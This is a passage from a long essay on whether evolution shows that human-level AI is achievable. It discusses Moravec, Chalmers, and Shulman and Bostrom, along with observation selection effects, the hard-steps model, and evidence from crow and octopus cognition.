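Microtubules also occur in the neurons of rats and crows, and even in yeast, so they cannot explain why people are better at mathematics than other animals. If the proposal were correct, it would rule out human-level intelligence in a digital computer, but not in a machine designed to use the same physical process.

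## The counterargument from evolution

Evolution produced the human brain, including whatever is special about it, without a plan. Mutations happen by chance, and those that help their carriers survive and reproduce tend to spread. If a process with no foresight can produce human intelligence, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so too. This argument has a serious gap, and clever animals matter to the debate mainly because evidence from them fills part of it.

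### From Moravec to Chalmers

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs, the group that includes snails and octopuses. Among the vertebrates, he thought birds, whales and elephants had each become clever independently of humans. Much of his evidence was anecdotal, such as a film of an octopus that pulled the cork from a fishbowl to reach a lobster.

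Moravec concluded that these examples "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Early aircraft builders lacked powerful engines, and he thought AI researchers likewise lacked computing power. He estimated that the computers of 1976 fell short of an intelligent nervous system by a factor of about a million, and that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

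John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" two decades earlier, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the AI ideas of the time would be enough, even with a billion times more processing power. He also remarked that some possible designs could never evolve, so engineers have options that evolution did not.

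Moravec's "short order" was too optimistic, but answering people who say "never" doesn't require a short timeline. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can probably produce it in a machine "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Evolution did this without intelligence, so people, who are intelligent, should be much faster.

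Chalmers also noted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He answered by rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who believes it took extraordinary luck has to reject the premise. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because people could have evolved by extraordinary luck without knowing it.

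### The premises

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine that possibility. They break the argument into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it was not extremely hard for evolution to produce it.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
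5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

If intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. If it is hard, such paths are rare and human-level intelligence evolves only with extraordinary luck. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example, it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

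Step 3 rests on a comparison between evolution and engineers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats the difficulty of evolving intelligence as an upper limit on the difficulty of engineering it. People have theories and can plan, and they have made fire, supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, all of which would be hard to evolve. But evolution has the advantage of huge populations and many generations.

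But step 3 is not a general law, because engineers still cannot even fully model some things that evolved early in Earth's history, such as the single-celled archaea. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the step needs reasons, independent of the evolutionary argument, to be optimistic about engineers. They add that someone optimistic enough would not need evolution as evidence at all.

### The observation selection effect

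The argument has a gap in step 2. Shulman explains it by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably not find it on Earth, so its presence is good evidence that it is not extremely hard.

The same reasoning fails for intelligence because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Similarly, a journalist who interviewed only lottery winners could not work out the odds of winning from how many of them had won.

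The existence of humans therefore fits both hypotheses, provided the universe is big enough for intelligence to appear somewhere. If the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the universe would have to be vastly bigger than the part astronomers can see, but many cosmologists take that possibility seriously.

### Two ways to correct for it

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. Someone who knows all this discovers that her room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

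The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, meaning some group to which they belong, such as humans or intelligent beings. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. The probability of heads is therefore

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

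or about 99%.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who accepts it begins by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her low room number is 100 times as likely on heads, so the two effects cancel and she gives each outcome a 50% chance.

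Under SSA alone, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve, because all such beings would observe that they had evolved in either case. Under SIA, the hypothesis that intelligence is not hard to evolve becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative, because it implies that many more planets have observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even evidence favouring the alternative by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter.

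SIA excludes the possibility that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, which is enough for step 2. It does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and nobody has seen signs of aliens, so it may be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

One problem with SIA is that it settles the question almost regardless of the biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA in a later paper, *The Singularity: A Reply*, but a sceptic about AGI need not accept it. The evolutionary argument would be more convincing if it also worked with SSA alone, but that requires evidence that the selection effect cannot explain.

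### Why clever animals outside the human line help

Any beings who evolved intelligence will find at least one line of descent that led to it, their own, but they need not find clever animals on other branches. If some stage on the way to intelligence required extraordinary luck, it would be very unlikely to happen twice on one planet, and observers would usually find that no other branch had passed it. Convergent evolution is therefore evidence that the stages other branches have passed did not require such luck.

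An animal's intelligence is evidence only about evolution after its ancestors separated from ours, because the earlier steps were shared and happened just once. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that humans last shared an ancestor with elephants about 100 million years ago, with crows about 300 million years ago, and with octopuses at least 560 million years ago. The ancestor we share with elephants was already a mammal with a neocortex, so elephants show only that the later stages happened more than once. The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Nearly everything that makes an octopus clever must therefore have evolved separately, so octopuses are the most informative of the three.

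Because of the selection effect, we could still be overlooking luck that all these lineages shared. For example, the Earth's geology or its place in the solar system might be unusually favourable, though this would hardly matter to an engineer. The common ancestor might also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The neurons that all these animals inherited may have a similarly lucky feature. Animal brains may also work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, in which case we can learn little about the evolution of ours from the evolution of theirs.

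Chalmers agrees that selection effects do not undercut the evidence from octopuses, but he gives the evolutionary argument only "a secondary role" and relies mainly on the argument that people will be able to simulate a human brain. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could get the data for such a simulation, so a reply to them has to rely more on the evolutionary argument.

### How much the evidence changes

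An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence from animals is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that human-level intelligence is not hard to evolve, and divides the remaining 60% equally among three places where an extreme barrier might lie: before nervous systems appeared, between the first nervous systems and minds like a crow's, and between such minds and ours.

Suppose also that clever animals outside the human line are equally likely to exist under three of the hypotheses, but 20 times less likely if the barrier is the middle one. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply each starting probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The middle barrier's 20% shrinks to 1%, the total becomes 40 + 20 + 1 + 20 = 81, and dividing each result by 81 gives the last column.

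| Hypothesis | Before | After multiplying | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hard | 40% | 40 | 49% |
| Barrier before nervous systems | 20% | 20 | 25% |
| Barrier between nervous systems and crow-level minds | 20% | 1 | 1% |
| Barrier between crow-level and human minds | 20% | 20 | 25% |

The evidence from animals almost rules out the middle barrier, but the total probability that intelligence is hard to evolve falls only from 60% to about 51%. Even if it ruled out that barrier completely, the total would still be 50%.

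The result depends heavily on where a person expected the barrier. Someone who gave 50% to the middle barrier and 5% to each of the others would go from 60% to about 24%. Animals are strong evidence against the view that the difficulty lies in getting from a worm to a crow, but almost no evidence against the view that it lies in getting from a crow to a person.

The effect on engineering is larger than the fall from 60% to 51% suggests. A barrier before nervous systems might be the origin of life or of complex cells, and nobody has to repeat those to build a computer. If only the two later barriers matter to engineers, the probability of a relevant barrier falls from 40% to about 26%. Nearly all of that 26% comes from the possible barrier between clever animals and humans.

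Shulman reaches a similar position without numbers. He thinks the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants leaves three possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.
- A hard step separates the intelligence of these animals from that of humans.
- The common ancestor's nervous system was a lucky find that happened to be easy to extend.

The lucky nervous system complicates the example, because engineers might have to reproduce that piece of luck.

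The absence of other species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that evolving it requires a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom note that the first such species may prevent others from appearing. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and have caused many extinctions.

### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The dates of evolutionary events provide further evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the warming Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about a billion years. Humans therefore appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period.

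In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing makes intelligence look improbable. Nobody knows how long intelligence takes to evolve on average, but we have no reason to expect that time to be close to the habitable life of a planet, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it is much longer and that humans were lucky.

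Brandon Carter proposed that the path to intelligence included a few hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time", meaning an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet.

Carter's conclusion counts against step 2 of the evolutionary argument, but his model also limits how many hard steps there can have been. Suppose that *n* of them must happen in order, each with a small, constant chance per year. The probability that all of them happen by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Now consider only the rare planets that complete all the steps within their habitable period *T*. The share of these that finish by time *t* is

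(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

For humans, *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. The figure falls to about 1% with 20 steps and about two in ten billion with 100. The history of life could therefore have included a few extraordinarily lucky events, but not hundreds.

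The chances of the individual steps cancel out of the formula, so we cannot tell from the dates how hard each step was. Hanson explains this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some locks would normally take a minute or less, and others 10 or 100 hours. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, the hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, even one with an expected time of a million years.

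In successful cases the hard steps also tend to be spread out over the whole period. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the appearance of humans was the last, the chance that any of the other six fell within those 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,500, or less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has been at most one hard step since then. This rules out a long series of hard steps between apes and humans, but one would be enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

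Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason why humans should have arrived so late if intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth could not support humans until relatively recently. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, so humans could not have lived during roughly the first 91% of the planet's history.

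Proponents of hard steps point to events that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. Mills and colleagues reply that such events may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first species to make the change may have kept others from repeating it by taking up the available space and resources. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to Carter's model, not refuted it.

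Later that year, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defended hard steps but added delays to the model, to allow for the time that the atmosphere took to change. If the delays add up to Δ, the average time of the last of *n* hard steps is

(*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

Watson takes *T* as 5.7 billion years, with humans appearing at 0.8*T*. With no delays, the formula gives *n* = 4 hard steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, it gives about 2.7, so he thinks there were two or three. His candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the origin of complex cells and the appearance of humans.

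The geology that Mills and colleagues describe reduces the number of hard steps but may not remove them all. For AGI, the important disagreement is whether the evolution of humans was a hard step. Watson thinks it was, because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply that many animals use tools, solve problems and learn from one another, and that related human species may have reached a similar level before dying out. The length of the wait doesn't settle this, because it could be explained by an event that takes a few hundred million years on average, or by a far less likely event that we can observe only because it produced us.

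Astronomers may be able to test the two models by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. Mills and colleagues would expect to find it often on old, Earth-like planets, while Watson would expect to find it almost never. But the result would mainly show whether photosynthesis was a hard step, which is irrelevant to building a mind.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Engineers could also copy evolution. A genetic algorithm makes many varied copies of a program, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. Unless evolution was extremely lucky, a large enough genetic algorithm should eventually produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how large the algorithm would have to be if it simulated every neuron in the history of animal life.

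They start with insects, which are very numerous. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, roughly the number in a fruit fly, makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life, so it must handle the equivalent of

10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons

in real time. The cost of each neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations a second, a realistic electrical model about a million, and the most detailed models up to 10,000 times more. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need only about one operation a second for each neuron.

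Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a slip, because 10³⁴ neurons at one operation per second each require 10³⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶, so even the corrected lower figure would require a billion billion K computers. They estimated that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. After a century at that rate, a supercomputer would be about 10¹⁵ times faster than the K computer but still a thousand times too slow for the corrected lower figure.

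The estimate could be far too low if intelligence was hard to evolve, because the simulation might then have to cover a vast number of planets before intelligence appeared on one of them. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

However, most of the evolution included in that estimate had little to do with intelligence. Natural selection also acted on digestion, camouflage and resistance to parasites, and it often selected against larger brains because they use so much energy. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, use simpler surroundings and avoid mutations they know are harmful. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings might amount to 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which.

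That uncertainty is too large for the estimate to support either side. Reducing the corrected lower figure by 25 orders of magnitude gives 10⁹ operations per second, less than an ordinary laptop can do, while reducing the upper figure by 5 gives 10³⁹, far beyond any planned computer. Engineers can also use methods other than simulated evolution, and the estimate doesn't indicate how much computing power those would need.

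## Crows: problem solving without a layered cortex

The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago, so crows did not inherit their abilities from anything like a primate. Crows are evidence against a sceptic's argument only if they lack the brain feature the sceptic considers necessary and still behave intelligently. The anatomy is fairly clear, but the behaviour is harder to interpret because critics have proposed simpler explanations for several of the best-known experiments.

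### The bird pallium

Reptiles, like mammals, have a layered pallium, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, so birds, with their clusters of neurons, are the exception. *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains* explains that the dorsal ventricular ridge takes up a large part of the bird brain. The ridge includes the mesopallium, the nidopallium and the arcopallium, and biologists have long disagreed about which parts of a mammal's brain correspond to these regions.

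*NSF Workshop Report*, a review of how researchers measure intelligence in animals, notes evidence that the sensory areas of bird brains have layers and columns. The circuits there partly resemble those of mammals. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* compares three types of neuron found in both birds and mammals. In birds, the neurons that carry signals within the forebrain send more feedback to the other two types than in mammals, and the neurons that receive sensory input also connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps to select movements. Crows therefore have some of the circuitry found in a mammal's cortex, although they lack its six layers.

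In mammals, the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain keeps information in mind, weighs options and restrains impulses. Birds have no prefrontal cortex, but a region towards the back of their pallium, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), does similar work. *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* traced the NCL's nerve fibres in carrion crows. The NCL receives signals from several senses and sends signals to the arcopallium, which helps control movement, so it is well placed to turn perceptions into decisions.

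Nieder attributes the flexible behaviour of crows mainly to parts of the pallium that evolved independently of the mammalian cortex, in *Neuroscience of cognitive control in crows*. Crows and primates both have trouble telling large quantities apart, perhaps because neurons in the NCL and the prefrontal cortex represent number in similar ways. Nieder told Nautilus that if the two codes are the same, there may be "one best neuronal solution to a common functional problem". This would mean that a brain can reach the solution without layers, but also that few good solutions exist.

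### Small brains with many neurons

*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) describes the cognitive abilities of crows and parrots as comparable to those of great apes, although these birds' brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams.

One comparison behind this view is a test of self-control. Food lies inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an open end instead of reaching straight for the food. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that ravens and chimpanzees both succeeded every time, although a chimpanzee's brain is roughly 26 times larger than a raven's. Jackdaws did better than bonobos and gorillas, whose brains are 70 to 94 times larger than theirs.

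Crows can solve problems with small brains partly because their neurons are small and tightly packed. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Crows and parrots also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than primates do.

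In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) counted the neurons in one hemisphere from each of four birds per species, using the counting method that Herculano-Houzel helped to develop. They paid particular attention to the mesopallium and nidopallium, which are mostly associative: they combine information rather than receiving it directly from the senses.

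| Species | Weight of pallium, one hemisphere | Neurons in pallium | Neurons in mesopallium and nidopallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 2.1 g | 409 million | 330 million |
| Carrion crow | 2.1 g | 336 million | 272 million |
| Hooded crow | 2.3 g | 302 million | 238 million |
| Ostrich | 7.5 g | 208 million | 124 million |
| Chicken | 0.4 g | 62 million | 46 million |
| Pigeon | 0.3 g | 40 million | 31 million |

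The ostrich has the largest brain of any bird, but nobody has reported an ostrich inventing a new way to get food. Its pallium weighs more than three times as much as a carrion crow's but contains fewer than two-thirds as many neurons. The crow has more than twice as many neurons as the ostrich in the associative regions. Ströckens and colleagues think these associative neurons are a main reason crows are clever.

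They also compare the associative regions of crows with the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, which has about 68 million neurons per hemisphere in a rhesus monkey and 115 million in a baboon. This comparison favours the crow because the mesopallium and nidopallium hold about 80% of the neurons in its pallium, while the prefrontal region holds only about 8% of those in a primate's cortex. At that ratio, a rhesus monkey has some 850 million cortical neurons per hemisphere, about two and a half times as many as a carrion crow has in its pallium. A human has about 24 times as many as the crow.

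Neuron counts only partly predict how well birds solve problems. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more pallial neurons also innovated more. But in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, parrots passed the transparent-tube test on 45% of trials, compared with 96% for crows and their close relatives, although the two groups have similar brain sizes and neuron densities. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the link between neuron counts and cognition too noisy to infer an animal's behaviour from its count.

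### Inherited parts and separate circuits

Birds lack a layered cortex but could still have inherited some of the neuron types found in its layers. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, a study of chickens and turtles, proposed that the last common ancestor of birds, reptiles and mammals already had several of these types. It suggested that mammals later stacked them in layers, while birds and reptiles arranged them side by side. However, *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* tested a few genes typical of the neocortex's deep layers and found that most of the bird pallium did not match those layers.

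Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 examined the question with much more data. All three used chickens, not crows, so their results apply to crows only to the extent that bird brains share a common plan.

Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared gene activity in individual cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which restrain the activity of other neurons, were common to all three groups. The excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, were similar in the part of the pallium that forms the hippocampus. Elsewhere they had diverged, although some similarities remained, such as between neurons in the mesopallium and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

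Hecker and colleagues, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, studied enhancers, stretches of DNA that control which cells use a gene. They also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar in birds and mammals, that excitatory neurons varied in how well they matched, and that the mesopallium was most similar to the deep cortical layers.

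In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced how sensory circuits develop in chickens, geckos and mice. These circuits have equivalent functions in the adult animals, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. The paper therefore suggests that birds and mammals evolved their advanced sensory processing separately.

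Birds and mammals thus inherited a pallium, most types of inhibitory neuron and the beginnings of a hippocampus from their common ancestor. The sensory circuits probably evolved at least twice. The likeness between the mesopallium and the deep cortical layers could be inherited or convergent. The crow is therefore good evidence that the same basic components can support intelligence in more than one arrangement. It does not show whether different components would work, or rule out that the ancestral components arose by luck.

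### Betty's hook

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty became famous for bending a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Her mate had flown off with the hooked tool, and her solution looked like a spontaneous invention. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, children fail the same task up to the age of five, and most do not succeed until they are eight.

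People knew at the time that wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from forked twigs, but nobody had seen them bend anything. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from natural plant stems. Ten of the birds deliberately bent the shaft. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled it with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done.

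Betty grew up in the wild before her capture, so she may have been following a routine her species already had. Rutz and colleagues don't rule out that she understood the problem. In a later study she learned, over many trials, to bend straight strips of aluminium and to straighten U-shaped ones. But the original experiment lacked a simple control task in which a straight wire would have worked. If she had bent the wire then too, she would have been doing it out of habit.

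Rutz and colleagues think rooks now provide the best evidence. Captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks, and because wild rooks do not use tools to find food, a habit of bending tools is less likely to explain this, though rooks may bend twigs when they build nests.

### Planning for a later task

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath tested five ravens. The birds first learned to open a box by dropping in a particular stone, and to exchange a token for food. Later, with the box out of sight, they could pick one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless things. They usually took the stone and used it when the box came back, even after a 17-hour delay. They did similarly well with the token.

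*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* says only that ravens "seem to" plan, and notes that others interpret the result differently. The ravens had used the stone to get food many times and had got nothing with the other objects, so they might have picked the stone because they had come to like it, without thinking about the box.

Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A neutral thing that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, as a bag of crisps does for a gull. In 2018 the biologist Johan Lind used a computer model of learning that included this mechanism to simulate the raven study and an earlier one on apes. The simulated animals chose the right objects, although the model had no mechanism for imagining the future.

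Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a test to meet this objection. The team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier studies, and they registered their method in advance. The crows first learned that a stick gets meat out of a tube, a stone opens a platform box, and a hook works a food dispenser. Each trial then had three stages:

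1. For one minute the crow saw a piece of apparatus with food inside.
2. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could take its choice back to the apparatus.

The crows learned this sequence with the tube alone, so the stick became the most rewarding object. In the test, they saw either the platform box or the dispenser, and the stick was always the wrong choice.

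Only four of the nine crows got through the training. One chose correctly on nine trials out of ten, two on seven, and the fourth on three. A crow that picked at random would average two correct choices, and its chance of getting seven or more would be less than 0.1%. If it had learned only to ignore the ball and the apple, that chance would be about 2%.

A preference for the most rewarded object cannot explain these results, but a more complicated association might. Each crow already knew which tool went with which apparatus, so it could have remembered which apparatus it had seen and picked the matching tool without imagining what would happen next. Boeckle and colleagues think this unlikely but accept that they cannot rule it out. They suggest testing this by removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow. A crow that was planning should then take the apple instead of a tool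 it can no longer use.

Individual crows' performance also varied from task to task. The crow that scored three out of ten was called Saturn. A crow of the same name, presumably the same bird, was right on all 20 trials in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, which tested planning in a task with several tools.

### Nested brackets

Another objection is that these abilities are narrow. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that many experiments have tested birds on their specialities, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food hiding in scrub jays. Natural selection could have produced these skills without producing general intelligence. Carrion crows do nothing in the wild that resembles pecking abstract symbols on a screen, so tests that require this are more informative about general intelligence.

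*Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) tested whether crows can handle recursion, which means placing a structure inside another of the same kind. In "The mouse the cat chased ran", for example, the clause "the cat chased" is inside another clause. Some linguists think only humans can do this.

Two carrion crows learned to peck four brackets in the order { [ ] } and then in the order { ( ) }. The researchers then showed them ( ) and [ ] together for the first time and rewarded any order. Two of the 24 possible orders, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], are properly nested, so a crow pecking at random would produce one of them about 8% of the time. The crows did so on 80 of 212 trials, or 38%. This was about as often as children aged three to four did, and more often than macaques did before extra training.

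Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, endorse a simpler explanation by Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot. The closing brackets had a border around them and always came last in training, so the crows could have learned to leave bordered symbols until later. They would then peck ( and [ first, in either order. If a crow pecked [ second, it would peck ] next, because it had learned to follow [ with ]. Only ) would be left, because the crows had also learned not to peck the same symbol twice. The crow would then have produced ( [ ] ) without using a rule about nesting.

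Liao and colleagues had tried to rule out such strategies by using three pairs of brackets. Six brackets can be arranged in 720 orders, only six of which are nested. The crows produced nested orders on 43% of trials. In some trials, no opening bracket had been next to its partner in training, so the crows could not repeat a learned step from one to the other.

A slightly different rule would still explain much of this. The two brackets in each pair had the same colour, and these crows had done earlier tasks that required choosing a matching picture. If a crow pecked the three unbordered symbols, then the one that matched its last peck, and then the remaining two in random order, it would produce a nested sequence half the time, more often than these crows did.

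The experiments are therefore weak evidence of recursion in crows, but better evidence that crows can learn a pattern of up to six steps and apply it to new combinations of symbols. Macaques, which have a layered cortex, did no better than crows in the version of the test that both species took.

### Regular and irregular shapes

Researchers have also proposed that a sense of geometry is unique to humans. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people six four-sided shapes, five of which differed only in size and rotation, and asked them to find the odd one out. People found it more easily when the shapes were regular, with right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. This held for French children and for Himba adults in Namibia who had little schooling. Baboons learned the task with other pictures, but regularity did not help them. *A geometric shape regularity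 effect in the human brain* says that the scarce evidence from other primates, including chimpanzees, is consistent with the baboon results.

Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), in *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, gave a similar test to two carrion crows. The birds first learned to peck the odd one out among stars, crescents and other pictures, but never among four-sided shapes alone. On their first ten trials with only four-sided shapes, one crow was right five times and the other six times, while guessing would give fewer than two correct answers on average. Over the first 60 trials they scored 48% and 57%.

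Both crows did better with more regular shapes from the early trials onwards, so they had probably not learned this during the test. They did worse than people overall. Like the Himba, they had particular trouble with the rhombus.

The crows had an easier task than the baboons, so the experiment does not show that crows have a better sense of geometry. The researchers made the odd shape by moving one corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% for the baboons. The crows also had to meet a stricter standard in training, which may have taught them to look more closely. A fair comparison would give baboons the larger differences too.

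It is also unclear what the crows noticed. In the 2021 study, an artificial neural network for recognising images made errors like those of the baboons, while human errors fitted a model that used geometric rules. Crows might use such rules, or their visual system might simply make some differences between shapes more obvious than others. In either case, if the result from these two birds holds up, an animal without a layered cortex shows an effect that was thought to be unique to humans.

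### What crows rule out

Few of these experiments prove that crows reason as people do. A sceptic's objection that crows only learn associations, and so are not intelligent in the relevant sense, would apply to apes too, because Lind's model reproduced the results of both the ape study and the raven study. If associations explain both results, the tests detected no advantage from the apes' layered cortex, and if they explain neither, ravens can plan without a layered cortex. So a six-layered cortex is not necessary for the kind of problem solving that researchers have found in apes and crows.

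Crows also show that such problem solving does not require a large or heavy brain. But crows have hundreds of millions of neurons in the pallium, so it may still require a large number of neurons.

Güntürkün and colleagues suggest more specific requirements. They list four features that clever birds and mammals evolved separately and that they think may be hard to replace: many associative neurons, a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas, and patterns of activity that hold information in working memory. Only the third feature involves a particular substance, and a sceptic who relied on it would have to show that nothing else could do dopamine's job.

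## Octopuses and elephants: two other kinds of large brain

Crows have no layered cortex, but they and humans inherited a pallium from a common ancestor. Octopuses have no pallium, because their ancestors separated from ours before the first vertebrates appeared. Octopuses are therefore a test of whether intelligence needs a vertebrate brain, and perhaps also of whether it needs a centralised one, since most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

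Elephants are mammals and have a neocortex, so they can't be used to test either claim. But they are useful for testing whether an animal's brain size or number of neurons predicts its intelligence.

### Neurons in the arms

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about as many as a dog. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, puts 350 million of them in the eight arms, 45–50 million in the central brain, and 120–180 million in the optic lobes, which process vision. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect these three parts. Even if all those fibres went to the arms, there would be one for about every 12,000 neurons there, so the arms must process much of what they sense by themselves.

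Early experiments on severed arms showed that an octopus arm can act without the brain. For up to three hours after amputation, the suckers still grasped whatever touched them, and a freshly severed arm pulled away when pricked. In a living octopus, the brain seems to choose an action, such as reaching, and leave the details of the movement to the arm. When researchers electrically stimulated the brain's highest movement centres, several arms moved in the same way at once, and they could not make any one arm move by itself.

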